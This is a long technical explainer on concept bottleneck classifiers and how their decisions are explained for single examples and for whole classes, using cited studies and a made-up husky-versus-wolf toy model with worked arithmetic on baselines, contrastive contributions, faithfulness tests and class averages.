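# Explaining a classifier by its concepts, for one example and for a whole class: what class averages show and what they hide

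## What is a concept-based classifier, and what can it say about its decisions?

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes using properties with human-readable names, called concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates whether the bird has a black crown, a striped wing or an orange beak, and then computes the species from those estimates. A person can inspect the estimates and overwrite any that are wrong. In an ordinary neural network, the layers between the pixels and the species contain only unnamed numbers, so it is hard to tell why the network chose one species over another.

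The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Computer-vision researchers were already predicting attributes before classes in 2009, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its present name and form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Knab, Steinmann and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on CBMs in *What’s in the Bottle?* (2026) and found that over 80% of them deal only with images, though CBMs also exist for text, tables and video.

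### The two stages

A CBM is two functions applied in sequence, f(g(x)). The function g takes the input x and returns one value for each of k concepts. In most image models, g is a deep network that produces one raw number per concept, and the sigmoid function maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. This value is the concept presence probability, the model's estimate of how likely the concept is to be present in the input. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, write it as P(C = 1 | X = x) and give the example of an object that is "red" with probability 0.9.

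The function f is the head. It turns the concept values c₁ to cₖ into a score for each class, also known as a logit, and in most published models it is linear:

score(y) = b(y) + w(y,1)·c₁ + w(y,2)·c₂ + … + w(y,k)·cₖ

Here b(y) is a constant for class y, and w(y,j) is the weight that links concept j to that class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, the sign of a single score is enough to choose between them. The word "bottleneck" means that the head receives nothing from the input except the concept values.

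Koh and colleagues built CBMs to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to distinguish 200 bird species. The x-ray models used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, with a small nonlinear head. The bird models used 112 attributes with a linear head. They trained the two stages in three ways. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concept values. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once on a weighted sum of class errors and concept errors, so the class task can change the concept values. The independent and sequential models got 24% of the bird test photographs wrong and the joint model 20%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knee x-rays, all three did at least as well as the ordinary network.

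In a CBM with a linear head, the step from concepts to class is a sum that anyone can check, but the step from pixels to concepts is still a deep network. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, call that part of their own model "mostly a black box". A CBM can therefore show that a high value for "a red head" raised the score for a woodpecker, but not why the value was high. Koh and colleagues add a caution about cause and effect. If someone lowers the value for "bone spurs" and the predicted grade drops, that shows how the model responds to its own concept value, not what would happen to the patient if the bone spurs were gone.

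### Hard and soft concepts

A CBM is hard if its head receives only zeros and ones, and soft if its head receives the probabilities. If the probability that a concept is present is 0.55 in one photograph and 0.99 in another, a hard CBM that rounds at 0.5 gives its head a 1 for both, so the head cannot use that concept to distinguish them. A soft linear head multiplies the concept's weight by 0.55 for the first photograph and by 0.99 for the second.

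Rounding is the simplest way to make hard values, but not the only one. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes a version in which the head runs on vectors of zeros and ones, and the prediction is the average of the results, weighted by each vector's probability. Uncertainty about a concept then affects the average, although each run of the head still treats the concept as either present or absent.

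Some models mix hard and soft concepts. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), the head learns from true zeros and ones but receives probabilities at test time. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes hard from soft models by what the head accepts at test time, so under its definition this mixture is soft.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that soft concepts carry more leakage, which is information about the class beyond whether the concept is present, while hard models are often less accurate. The difference in accuracy can be small. In Park's runs, the soft model named 67.5% of birds correctly and the hard model 67.3%, a gap well within the spread between training runs. The difference was clearer on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where the soft model got 39.3% right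 and the hard model 38.0%.

A number between 0 and 1 in the concept layer is also not always a probability. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) takes a score for how well an image matches a phrase and rescales it so that the lowest score in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so a value of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the phrase applies. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint classifiers feed the head the raw numbers from before the sigmoid, which can be negative. Low values are ambiguous even in a model that outputs probabilities. Knab and colleagues point out that a value near zero for "outdoors" may mean weak evidence, positive evidence of an indoor scene, or a photograph that doesn't show whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

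### Where the concepts come from

Someone or something has to choose the model's concepts and teach the model to detect them. In the early models, people did both. Radiologists labelled each knee x-ray. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one crowd worker per photograph labelled the birds for 312 attributes. Because those labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", for example, every crow got it. They then dropped attributes that belonged to too few species, which left 112.

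The vote removes mistakes, but it also removes every difference between two photographs of the same species, such as male or female plumage, or whether a leg is visible. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels agree with the original ones on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% among the labels that workers had marked as most certain, so careless labelling cannot be the main reason for the mismatch. Much of the research on CBMs uses these voted labels.

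Labelling by hand takes a lot of work, so many newer models use vision-language models instead, which are networks trained on pictures together with text. Oikarinen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories that contain it. They deleted phrases that were too long, too close to a class name or too close to each other. Then they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a phrase match, to train one unit of the concept layer for each remaining phrase. The prompt about surroundings adds concepts for the setting of a photograph to those for parts of the animal or object, so the model's explanations can include both.

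Machine-made concept labels can come from CLIP scores, from asking a vision-language model whether the concept is in the picture, or from a detector that draws a box around it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) checked all three against human labels, measuring precision (how often a label is right) and recall (how many of the right labels the model finds). On the birds, the detector, Grounding DINO, reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On photographs of celebrities, the best model, LLaVA, reached 0.69 and 0.67. On computer-drawn coloured shapes, CLIP reached only 0.32 and 0.30, perhaps because such pictures don't look much like its training data. These models were small and are now old, and Debole and colleagues thought that larger ones might do better, so the figures are a better guide to the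 labels behind many published CBMs than to what a current model could supply. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) takes a mixed approach, spreading a few expert labels to similar images, and reports concept values that are more accurate and better calibrated than those from machine labels alone.

Another approach is to find the concepts first and name them afterwards. An algorithm such as a sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns in a network's internal activity, and a person or a language model then names them. The designer doesn't have to guess the right vocabulary in advance but can't prescribe it either, and a name may fit its pattern badly.

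Finally, researchers can read concepts out of an ordinary network that has no bottleneck. They record the activity of an inner layer on labelled examples and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from it. When Koh and colleagues did this with their ordinary bird network, the probes got 9.3% of concept labels wrong, against 3.1% to 3.4% for the CBMs. An accurate probe shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but the network's decision may not depend on that information. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAV, a method that tests for such dependence. TCAV reports the share of examples for which a small shift of the inner activity in the direction of the concept would raise the class score. A CBM with a linear head needs no such test for its second stage, because researchers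 can read the weights directly.

### Presence, weight and contribution

Three numbers describe a concept in such a model, and they are easy to confuse. The presence probability is how likely the input is to show the concept, for example how likely this bird is to have a solid-coloured belly. The weight is part of the head, and it sets how far and in which direction a solid-coloured belly would move the score for this species. Training fixes the weight, so it is the same for every photograph. The contribution is the part of a class score that comes from one concept for one input. It depends on the weight and on how far the concept value lies from a reference value, the baseline.

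Park's explanation of a single photograph shows that a concept can contribute heavily to a decision even with a presence probability near zero. The model correctly identified a rose-breasted grosbeak, a bird with a red patch on a white breast. The largest contribution came from "solid belly pattern", which had a presence probability of 0.00. That concept has a negative weight for the grosbeak and a higher value in the average training photograph, so its absence raised the score. Five of the eight largest contributions came from concepts that were less likely than average. A list of the concepts found in the picture would have left out most of what decided the classification. Conversely, "has feathers" would have a probability near 1 for every bird, so it would not help distinguish one species from another.

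People often mistake a concept's weight for its contribution. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) defines a concept's importance for a class as the absolute size of its weight, and takes a higher value to mean that the concept contributes more. This measure may roughly describe the head, but it discards the weight's sign and is the same whether or not an input has the concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) separates weight from contribution by writing each contribution as a factor that is constant across inputs times a factor specific to each input. *FaCT* (2025) also separates how active a concept is in an image from how much it contributes to a class, since a class score may not rely equally on every place where the concept appears.

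Contributions are useful because they can be added together, along with a remainder for whatever the named concepts leave out. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), the remainder is a constant for each class. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies a similar sum to the words a language model produces. Its remainder is larger and includes both concepts not yet named and a residual that no concept covers.

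### One example or a whole class

An explanation is local if it covers a single decision and global if it describes how the model behaves across many inputs. Bjøru and colleagues note that a global explanation may cover all the data or only a group of examples with something in common, such as a class.

Oikarinen and colleagues give both kinds. Their local explanation of one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker ranks "a red head" first among the contributions, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also supports the classification. Their global explanation of the classes "orange" and "lemon" is a drawing of the weights. "Citrus fruit" has strong links to both classes, while the colours orange and yellow distinguish them.

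Researchers can also describe a class by averaging either the presence probabilities or the contributions over its examples. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) does this with microscope slides of tissue. Each slide gets a profile, which lists concepts with their contributions, and the average of many profiles is used to describe what separates the two classes. A drawing of weights and an average over examples are both global, but only the average depends on which examples are being described. For instance, replacing photographs of whole oranges with photographs of peeled ones would change the averages but not the weights.

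### A toy classifier

A small made-up model will serve for worked examples. It is a soft CBM with a linear head, and it tells huskies from wolves by four concepts: snow, a harness, blue eyes and fur. All its numbers are invented. The head computes one score,

husky score = −2 + 3·snow + 3·harness + 1·blue eyes + 0.1·fur

and a positive score means "husky". The data hold equally many huskies and wolves, and each species falls into two halves. The table gives the presence probabilities, which are the same for every animal within a half, and repeats the weights in the last row.

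| Group | Share of all animals | Snow | Harness | Blue eyes | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies, snowy half | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Huskies, harness half | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Wolves, snowy half | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Wolves, snowless half | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| *Weight in the husky score* | | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |

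## How is a single prediction explained by its concepts?

With a linear head, explaining one prediction means dividing the class score among the concepts. The head computes the score as a sum, so the most direct method assigns each concept its own term, which is its weight times its presence probability. For a husky from the snowy half of the toy data, snow has a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 2.7 to the husky score. Harness contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, blue eyes 0.5 and fur 0.095. Adding the constant of −2 gives a total of 1.595, and the model classifies the animal as a husky.

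The sum is correct, but two of the contributions are odd. Fur contributes positively although every animal in the data has the same fur probability, so fur cannot help to tell huskies from wolves. Harness contributes +0.3 although the model gives it a low probability, and a missing harness should count against "husky". Under this rule, a concept with a probability of 0 always contributes 0, however large its weight.

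### Measuring from an average input

Both oddities arise because the rule compares the animal with an imaginary input in which every concept has a probability of 0. Comparing it with the average training input makes more sense. Let pⱼ be the probability of concept j in this input and mⱼ its average over the training set. Since pⱼ = mⱼ + (pⱼ − mⱼ), each term of the score splits in two:

score(y) = [b(y) + w(y,1)·m₁ + … + w(y,k)·mₖ] + w(y,1)·(p₁ − m₁) + … + w(y,k)·(pₖ − mₖ)

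The part in brackets is the score of an input whose concepts all have average values. Each term after it is one concept's contribution, which is the concept's weight times its value minus its average. The bracketed part and the contributions add up exactly to the input's score.

In the toy data, the averages are 0.5 for snow, 0.25 for harness, 0.3 for blue eyes and 0.95 for fur, and an input with those values scores 0.645. For the snowy husky, snow contributes 3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +1.2, harness 3 × (0.1 − 0.25) = −0.45, blue eyes +0.2 and fur 0. Adding these to 0.645 gives 1.595 again. Fur no longer contributes to the explanation, and the missing harness now counts against "husky".

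Oikarinen and colleagues use a slightly different form of the same rule. They rescale each concept's values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, then multiply by the weight. The rescaling changes the weights but not the contributions. Snow has a standard deviation of 0.4 in the toy data, so the husky's 0.9 becomes 1, the weight becomes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the product is still 1.2. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* standardises its concepts the same way, so each class's constant in that model is the score of an average image.

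The baseline doesn't mathematically have to be the training average, and other baselines give different explanations of the same score. The table shows explanations of the snowy husky's score under four baselines.

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Snow | Harness | Blue eyes | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts at 0 | −2 | +2.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.095 |
| Average training input | 0.645 | +1.2 | −0.45 | +0.2 | 0 |
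| Average wolf | −0.305 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Wolf in snow | 0.895 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1.595. Blue eyes matter more than the harness when contributions are measured from zero, but less when they are measured from the training average, where the harness counts against "husky". When the baseline is a wolf in snow, snow contributes nothing and blue eyes contribute the most. All four rows are correct, but their baselines differ, so a chart of contributions is hard to interpret if it doesn't state its baseline. The training average also depends on which examples are in the training set. If the set had more snowy photographs, snow would contribute less to the prediction for the same husky.

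Because contributions are additive, researchers can also sum them over several outputs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a concept's contribution to a passage is the sum of its contributions to the tokens (words or word pieces) that the model produces.

### Evidence from absent concepts

An absent concept can support a class, as "solid belly pattern" did in Park's explanation of the rose-breasted grosbeak, because a negative weight times a negative distance from the average is positive. Park marks a concept "NOT" when it is less likely than in the average training photograph. The model gave the grosbeak a probability of 83%, and the eight largest contributions were these:

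| Concept, largest contribution first | Presence probability |
|---|---|
| NOT solid belly pattern | 0.00 |
| NOT solid breast pattern | 0.00 |
| Multi-coloured breast pattern | 1.00 |
| NOT all-purpose bill shape | 0.00 |
| White upper tail | 0.79 |
| NOT bill about as long as the head | 0.00 |
| White under tail | 0.80 |
| NOT black bill | 0.20 |

Park notes that the list fits the marks people use to identify the species, a red patch on a white breast and a black-and-white tail. The "NOT" in the last row is relative. The model gives a 20% chance that the bill is black, and the concept is labelled "NOT" only because that chance is lower than in the average photograph. Two of the rows describe nearly the same fact, since a breast with several colours is not a solid colour. The contributions add up exactly to the bird's average score but not to the 83%, because Park's model averages probabilities,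 and the conversion from scores to probabilities is not linear.

Absence also matters in image classifiers without a bottleneck, where it is harder to see. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) took the images that most strongly activated each unit in a late layer of a standard network and pasted a small patch into a corner. Random patches lowered the average activation only from 0.18 to 0.16. Patches showing whatever activated the unit least lowered it to 0.03, so the unit had been responding partly to the absence of those patterns. In the examples they examined, the suppressing patterns often came from closely related classes, such as another breed of dog.

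Attribution methods, which credit parts of the input for an output, usually miss the effect of a concept's absence, because a missing snout has no pixels to highlight. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes. If the model relies on the absence of a snout to recognise one breed, a snout in a picture of another breed gets a negative value.

They also showed that the omission has practical consequences. They trained a skin-lesion classifier on photographs in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. The model classified only 51% of images without patches correctly. A training penalty that stopped it from using the patch as evidence for "benign" raised this to 77%. But when they put patches next to malignant lesions, the model recognised only 17% of these lesions as malignant, because it still used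 a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising that as well raised accuracy to 43% on malignant lesions with patches and to 81% on images without patches, which matched a model trained on data without the bias.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has an advantage here because its concept layer assigns a value even to an absent concept. Whether the explanation uses that value depends on the baseline.

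### Why this class rather than that one?

Most classifiers compute a separate score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) concludes that the score of a single class does not determine the prediction, and that two very different explanations of that score can belong to the same prediction. *How to Probe* (2025) points out that adding the same numbers to the weights of every class does not change the usual training loss, so training does not determine whether a contribution to a single class is positive or negative.

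Suppose that the toy model had one score for "husky" and one for "wolf", with snow weights of −1 and −4. For the snowy husky, snow would then contribute −0.4 to the husky score, as if it were evidence against a husky. But it would contribute −1.6 to the wolf score, so the husky would gain 1.2 on the wolf, exactly as before. To explain why the model chose class y rather than class z, one therefore has to use the difference between their weights:

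contribution of concept j to "y rather than z" = (w(y,j) − w(z,j)) · (pⱼ − mⱼ)

Any amount added to a concept's weight for both classes cancels when their scores are compared. A shared concept such as "citrus fruit" may rank first in the explanations of both "orange" and "lemon", but it does little to explain why a model chose one over the other. The original toy model has only one score, which already contrasts the two classes.

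With many classes, we have to choose which other class to compare the predicted one with. The runner-up is a natural choice for explaining why the model nearly predicted a different class. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, compares each class with all the others at once by subtracting from each weight its mean over the classes. A concept with the same weight for every class then contributes nothing.

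Another option is to explain the softmax probability instead of the score. The slope of the log-probability of class y with respect to concept j is w(y,j) minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' weights for that concept, so the most probable rival classes count most. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method of this kind, corrected parts of it and got good results with newer network types. But *Not Just a Black Box* warns that the signal weakens when the model is very confident, because a probability close to 1 hardly changes.

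Comparing a class with all its rivals also involves far more concepts. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so its explanation of one score is short. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) counted the concepts that affect the score of at least one class for a given image. They found an average of 4,238 in Oikarinen and colleagues' model. Their own model keeps only the concepts that best match the image, which reduces the number to 42.

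One can also explain a choice between classes without dividing up a score. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for a minimal set of concepts whose change is enough to alter the prediction, and a minimal set that guarantees the prediction as long as it stays unchanged. "Minimal" means that every concept in the set is needed. For the snowy husky, both sets contain only snow. Setting snow to 0 lowers the score to −1.105, which changes the prediction to wolf. Keeping snow at 0.9 and setting every other concept to 0 leaves a score of 0.7, so the prediction is still husky. This kind of explanation is short and needs no average as a baseline, but it doesn't show how much each concept contributes, and here it omits the missing harness.

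### Concepts that exclude one another

A different ambiguity arises when the probabilities of several concepts always add up to one. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, built a CBM that grades pain in sheep from photographs of their faces. Its linear head receives eight concept scores, three for the ears (flat, rotated or flipped), two for the eyes and three for the nose. The three ear scores add up to one.

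If someone adds 5 to the weights of all three ear states, the class score rises by 5 whatever the ears look like, and subtracting 5 from the constant cancels the change. The data therefore don't determine whether the weight for "ear flat" is positive or negative, and only the differences between the ear weights are meaningful. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán remove the ambiguity by subtracting the mean weight within each region. The resulting weights for "moderate pain" are +0.135 for a flat ear, +0.568 for a rotated one and −0.702 for a flipped one. For "no pain", they fall from +0.107 for flat to +0.002 for rotated and −0.109 for flipped. This order matches the clinical order of severity, which the model was not given. The clinical order also emerged for the eyes, but not for the nose.

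This problem partly affects contributions too. If the baseline is the training average, adding a constant a to the ear weights changes each contribution by a·(pⱼ − mⱼ). The probabilities pⱼ add up to one over the three states, as do their averages mⱼ, so these changes cancel. The total contribution of the ears is safer to report because it stays the same even when its division among the states changes. In the sheep model, the changes cancel exactly only if the photograph shows one ear. With two ears, the model takes the higher score for each state, and the three scores can add up to more than one.

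Park's model does not force the probabilities of the different breast patterns to add up to one. If they nearly do, though, the data provide little basis for dividing the credit between "not solid" and "multi-coloured".

### Heads that are not linear

If the head is a small neural network, a concept has no single weight, because its effect depends on the values of the other concepts. A common substitute for the weight is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the concept value changes. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the concept value:

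contribution of concept j = cⱼ · ∂score/∂cⱼ

With a linear head, the gradient is the weight, so the formula gives weight times probability, with zero as the baseline. *ConSim* (2025) uses the formula for concepts that feed directly into a network's last layer, both because it is simple and fast and because *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) proves that certain attribution methods are optimal at that point.

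*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) compares gradient times input with two other rules. Insertion adds one concept to an empty baseline and measures the change. Occlusion removes one concept from the full input. The three rules agree for a linear head with a constant term, but they generally disagree once the output passes through a softmax, and their contributions may no longer add up.

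The toy model can illustrate this if we explain the probability of "husky" instead of the score. The sigmoid turns the snowy husky's score of 1.595 into a probability of 0.83, and the score of −2 for an input without any concepts into 0.12. The contributions should therefore add up to 0.71.

| Rule | Contribution of snow | Sum over all four concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | 0.58 | 0.72 |
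| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Gradient times input greatly underestimates the effect of removing the snow because the sigmoid saturates. At a probability of 0.83 the curve is already flattening, so a small change in snow has little effect, although removing it altogether would have a large one. *ConceptM³oE* (2026), a model for tissue slides in which one layer of concepts feeds another, avoids most of this problem by taking gradients of the scores before the sigmoid is applied. According to the paper, the method still describes only the model's behaviour close to the given input and doesn't measure the effect of removing the concept.

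Integrated gradients, the last row of the table, deals with saturation by following the output all the way from the baseline to the input. It moves every concept along a straight line from its baseline value bⱼ to its actual value cⱼ, averages the gradient over that path, and multiplies the average by the distance:

contribution of concept j = (cⱼ − bⱼ) · average over the path of ∂output/∂cⱼ

For a smooth head, the contributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) gives saturation as its reason for using a path rather than a single gradient, and applies the method to pixels, with a black image as the baseline. *Guided by Stars* (2025) applies it to concept values computed from time series. It cites the guarantees that relevant inputs get a nonzero contribution and that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation.

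Neither guarantee helps with the choice of baseline. If the baseline is zero, integrated gradients and gradient times input both give no credit to a concept whose value is zero, so neither method shows the effect of a concept's absence. The path from the baseline can also run through values that weren't in the head's training data, such as 0.5 for harness when the head was trained only on zeros and ones. Even when the credits add up to the correct total, a concept's credit may differ from the effect of removing it. In the table, snow gets 0.53, but setting it to zero lowers the probability by 0.58.

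The scale of the concept values also affects the explanation. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) traced the decisions of four CBMs back to their 112 concepts. In the two models with a sigmoid before the head, only concepts predicted as present received credit, all of it positive. In the two without a sigmoid, concepts predicted as present received mostly negative credit. Negative credit for a visible feature may therefore reflect how the model encodes its concepts rather than evidence against the class.

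### Checking an explanation against the model

For a CBM with a linear head, the complete list of contributions reproduces the score exactly. Explanations of ordinary networks have no such guarantee if an algorithm finds the concepts after training, so researchers need to test whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network computes. Many researchers delete the concepts that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. Kumar and Ahuja object in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting a concept to zero may leave traces of it or disturb other concepts, and can put the network into a state that no real image would produce.

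Their alternative, SURF, treats the explanation as a small model. It multiplies each concept's value by the importance the explanation assigns to it, adds up the products for each class, and compares the sums with the network's real outputs. One error measure is the average difference between the class scores. The other is half the summed difference between the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

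To check the test, Kumar and Ahuja used explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They made a perfect one by copying the weights of the network's last layer. They then replaced its importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts too. A sound test should give a higher error at each step. They compared SURF with the tests from two earlier explanation methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, on a network that recognises everyday objects. The table gives the errors in the class probabilities and includes only one of the two versions of the ConceptSHAP test.

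| Explanation | SURF | ICE test | ConceptSHAP test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

The ICE test can't detect the random importances because it doesn't use importances, and the ConceptSHAP test gives the fully random explanation the best score of the three. Only SURF ranks the three correctly. Its last two probability errors are close, but the differences in class scores, 2.70 and 3.17, separate them more clearly. With random importances, the explanation still gave the same top class as the network 97.5% of the time, so agreement on the top class is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

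Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods with five concepts per class. On the object photographs, a sparse autoencoder did best, with a probability error of 0.195. HU-MCD agreed with the network's top class 99.7% of the time but had an error of 0.384. When allowed more concepts, four of the methods barely improved or got worse.

SURF applies only to concepts taken from a network's final layer, and Kumar and Ahuja did not test CBMs. But the same concern applies to a CBM when its explanation shows only the largest contributions. If a chart for the snowy husky left out the harness, its bars would add up to 2.045 instead of 1.595.

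Even a complete and exact list can mislead if the concepts don't match their names. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained their sheep model without labels for the ears, eyes and nose, it graded pain about as well as with them, and its contributions still added up exactly. But it named the right state for only 11% of regions, down from 80%. The model trained with labels also misapplied "nose extended in a V", the most severe nose state, which occurs only once in the data. In a sample of twelve test images, it assigned that state to six of the eleven noses, all of them labelled relaxed. In one photograph of a pain-free sheep, the state contributed +0.306 to "no pain", although it is meant to indicate severe pain.

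## How is a class explained by averaging over its examples?

The explanation of a single prediction gives one number per concept. The simplest way to explain a class is to average these numbers over its examples, and they can be either presence probabilities or contributions. If class y has n examples, and pᵢⱼ is the presence probability of concept j in example i, the class average is

average presence of concept j in class y = (p₁ⱼ + p₂ⱼ + … + pₙⱼ) / n

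Averaging contributions instead gives the class profile. If aᵢⱼ is the contribution of concept j to the class score for example i, then

average contribution of concept j to class y = (a₁ⱼ + a₂ⱼ + … + aₙⱼ) / n

With a linear head and the training average mⱼ as the baseline, each contribution aᵢⱼ equals w(y,j)·(pᵢⱼ − mⱼ). The weight and baseline are the same for every example in the class, so the average contribution is the weight times the difference between the class average of pᵢⱼ and mⱼ. One can therefore compute the class profile from the weights and averages without going back to the examples. This shortcut fails for a nonlinear head, where one has to compute every contribution and then average.

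The table gives both averages for the toy classifier. The contributions are to the husky score, with the training average as the baseline.

| Concept | Average presence, huskies | Average presence, wolves | Average contribution, huskies | Average contribution, wolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harness | 0.5 | 0 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Blue eyes | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Fur | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

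For huskies, fur has the highest average presence but an average contribution of zero. Harness has the largest average contribution, although huskies have on average only a 50% chance of wearing one. Snow's average contribution is also zero, because it contributes +1.2 in one half of the class and −1.2 in the other.

The weights give another ranking, with snow and harness tied at the top. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) explains classes with a drawing of the weights, as Oikarinen and colleagues do. In one example, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a picture of a skin lesion and diagnosed basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. A drawing of the weights can show that these nests count towards carcinoma, but not how often the model detects them.

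Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far such rankings differ. They added a concept layer to a trained bird classifier and ranked 112 concepts for each test image. According to human annotations, the concept with the highest value was present in 84.3% of the images, compared with 49.3% for the concept with the largest contribution and 39.2% for the one with the highest weight.

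Aysel and colleagues see the 49.3% as a sign that the explanations are unreliable. Some of the absent concepts may be legitimate evidence, though, and the percentage doesn't separate these from errors. Concept values in this type of model can be negative, so an absent concept with a negative weight can raise the class score, as "solid belly pattern" did for the grosbeak.

They also compared three class-level scores with the annotations: the weight, the average concept value, and the product of the two. A similarity of 1 means that a concept's scores follow the annotations perfectly across the 200 species. The similarities varied widely for all three scores, and some were negative. The weights for "black eye colour", for example, had a similarity of −0.63. Even a good model's weights need not follow the annotations closely, because a weight reflects what a concept adds to all the others.

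### Average presence in each layer of a network

Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, use average presence to look for biases in ordinary image networks. Their tool, BAGEL, trains a probe for every concept on each layer of the network. It then averages the probe's probabilities over the images of a class:

model average for concept j, class y and layer ℓ = (p₁ⱼ + p₂ⱼ + … + pₙⱼ) / n, with each p taken from the probe on layer ℓ

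BAGEL compares this average with the share of the class's images that have the concept. If a dataset has no concept labels, CLIP supplies them.

BAGEL shows the comparison as a graph that links classes to concepts. It draws an edge if the share in the data or the model's average in at least one layer reaches 0.5, a threshold that users can change. The edge is green if both reach the threshold, blue if only the share does, and red if only the average does. Its width shows the highest average across the layers.

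Chorna and colleagues tested eight networks, from the small AlexNet to the much deeper ResNeXt101. The five datasets covered huskies and wolves, kit foxes and red foxes, styles of architecture, skin lesions, and a set of white dogs and black cats. Colours and textures appeared mainly in the early layers, and parts of objects in the later ones. For the foxes, most edges in one layer of a ResNet50 were green, but those for "grassland" and "white underside" were blue, and those for "brown" and "forest" were red. For the huskies and wolves, a late layer of a DenseNet121 had red edges for "forest", "mountain" and "wood".

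Chorna and colleagues suggest that the DenseNet may have learned to associate these backgrounds with one of the classes, perhaps wolves. The averages alone can't establish this because, as the paper notes, a concept can be detectable without influencing the decision. A red edge can also come from a probe that overestimates the concept.

The threshold can also leave out informative concepts. A concept present in 40% of a class gets no edge if the model's averages are also below 0.5. If 40% of huskies and no wolves wore a harness, a harness would be proof of a husky, but the graph would leave it out. Because of the threshold, the colours can also exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. A concept with a share of 0.49 in the data and a model average of 0.51 gets a red edge, but one with 0.05 and 0.45 gets none. BAGEL also computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much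 two sets of probabilities differ and needs no threshold.

To compare BAGEL with other methods, Chorna and colleagues took the five concepts most strongly associated with one class in the data and counted how many of them each method found. A method scores well on this test if it recovers associations in the data, whether or not the network relies on them.

### Comparing a class with other classes

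In a BAGEL graph of the toy data, the thickest edges from "husky" and from "wolf" would both lead to fur. A high class average may describe a class correctly without distinguishing it from any other, so it needs to be compared with the same concept's average in other classes.

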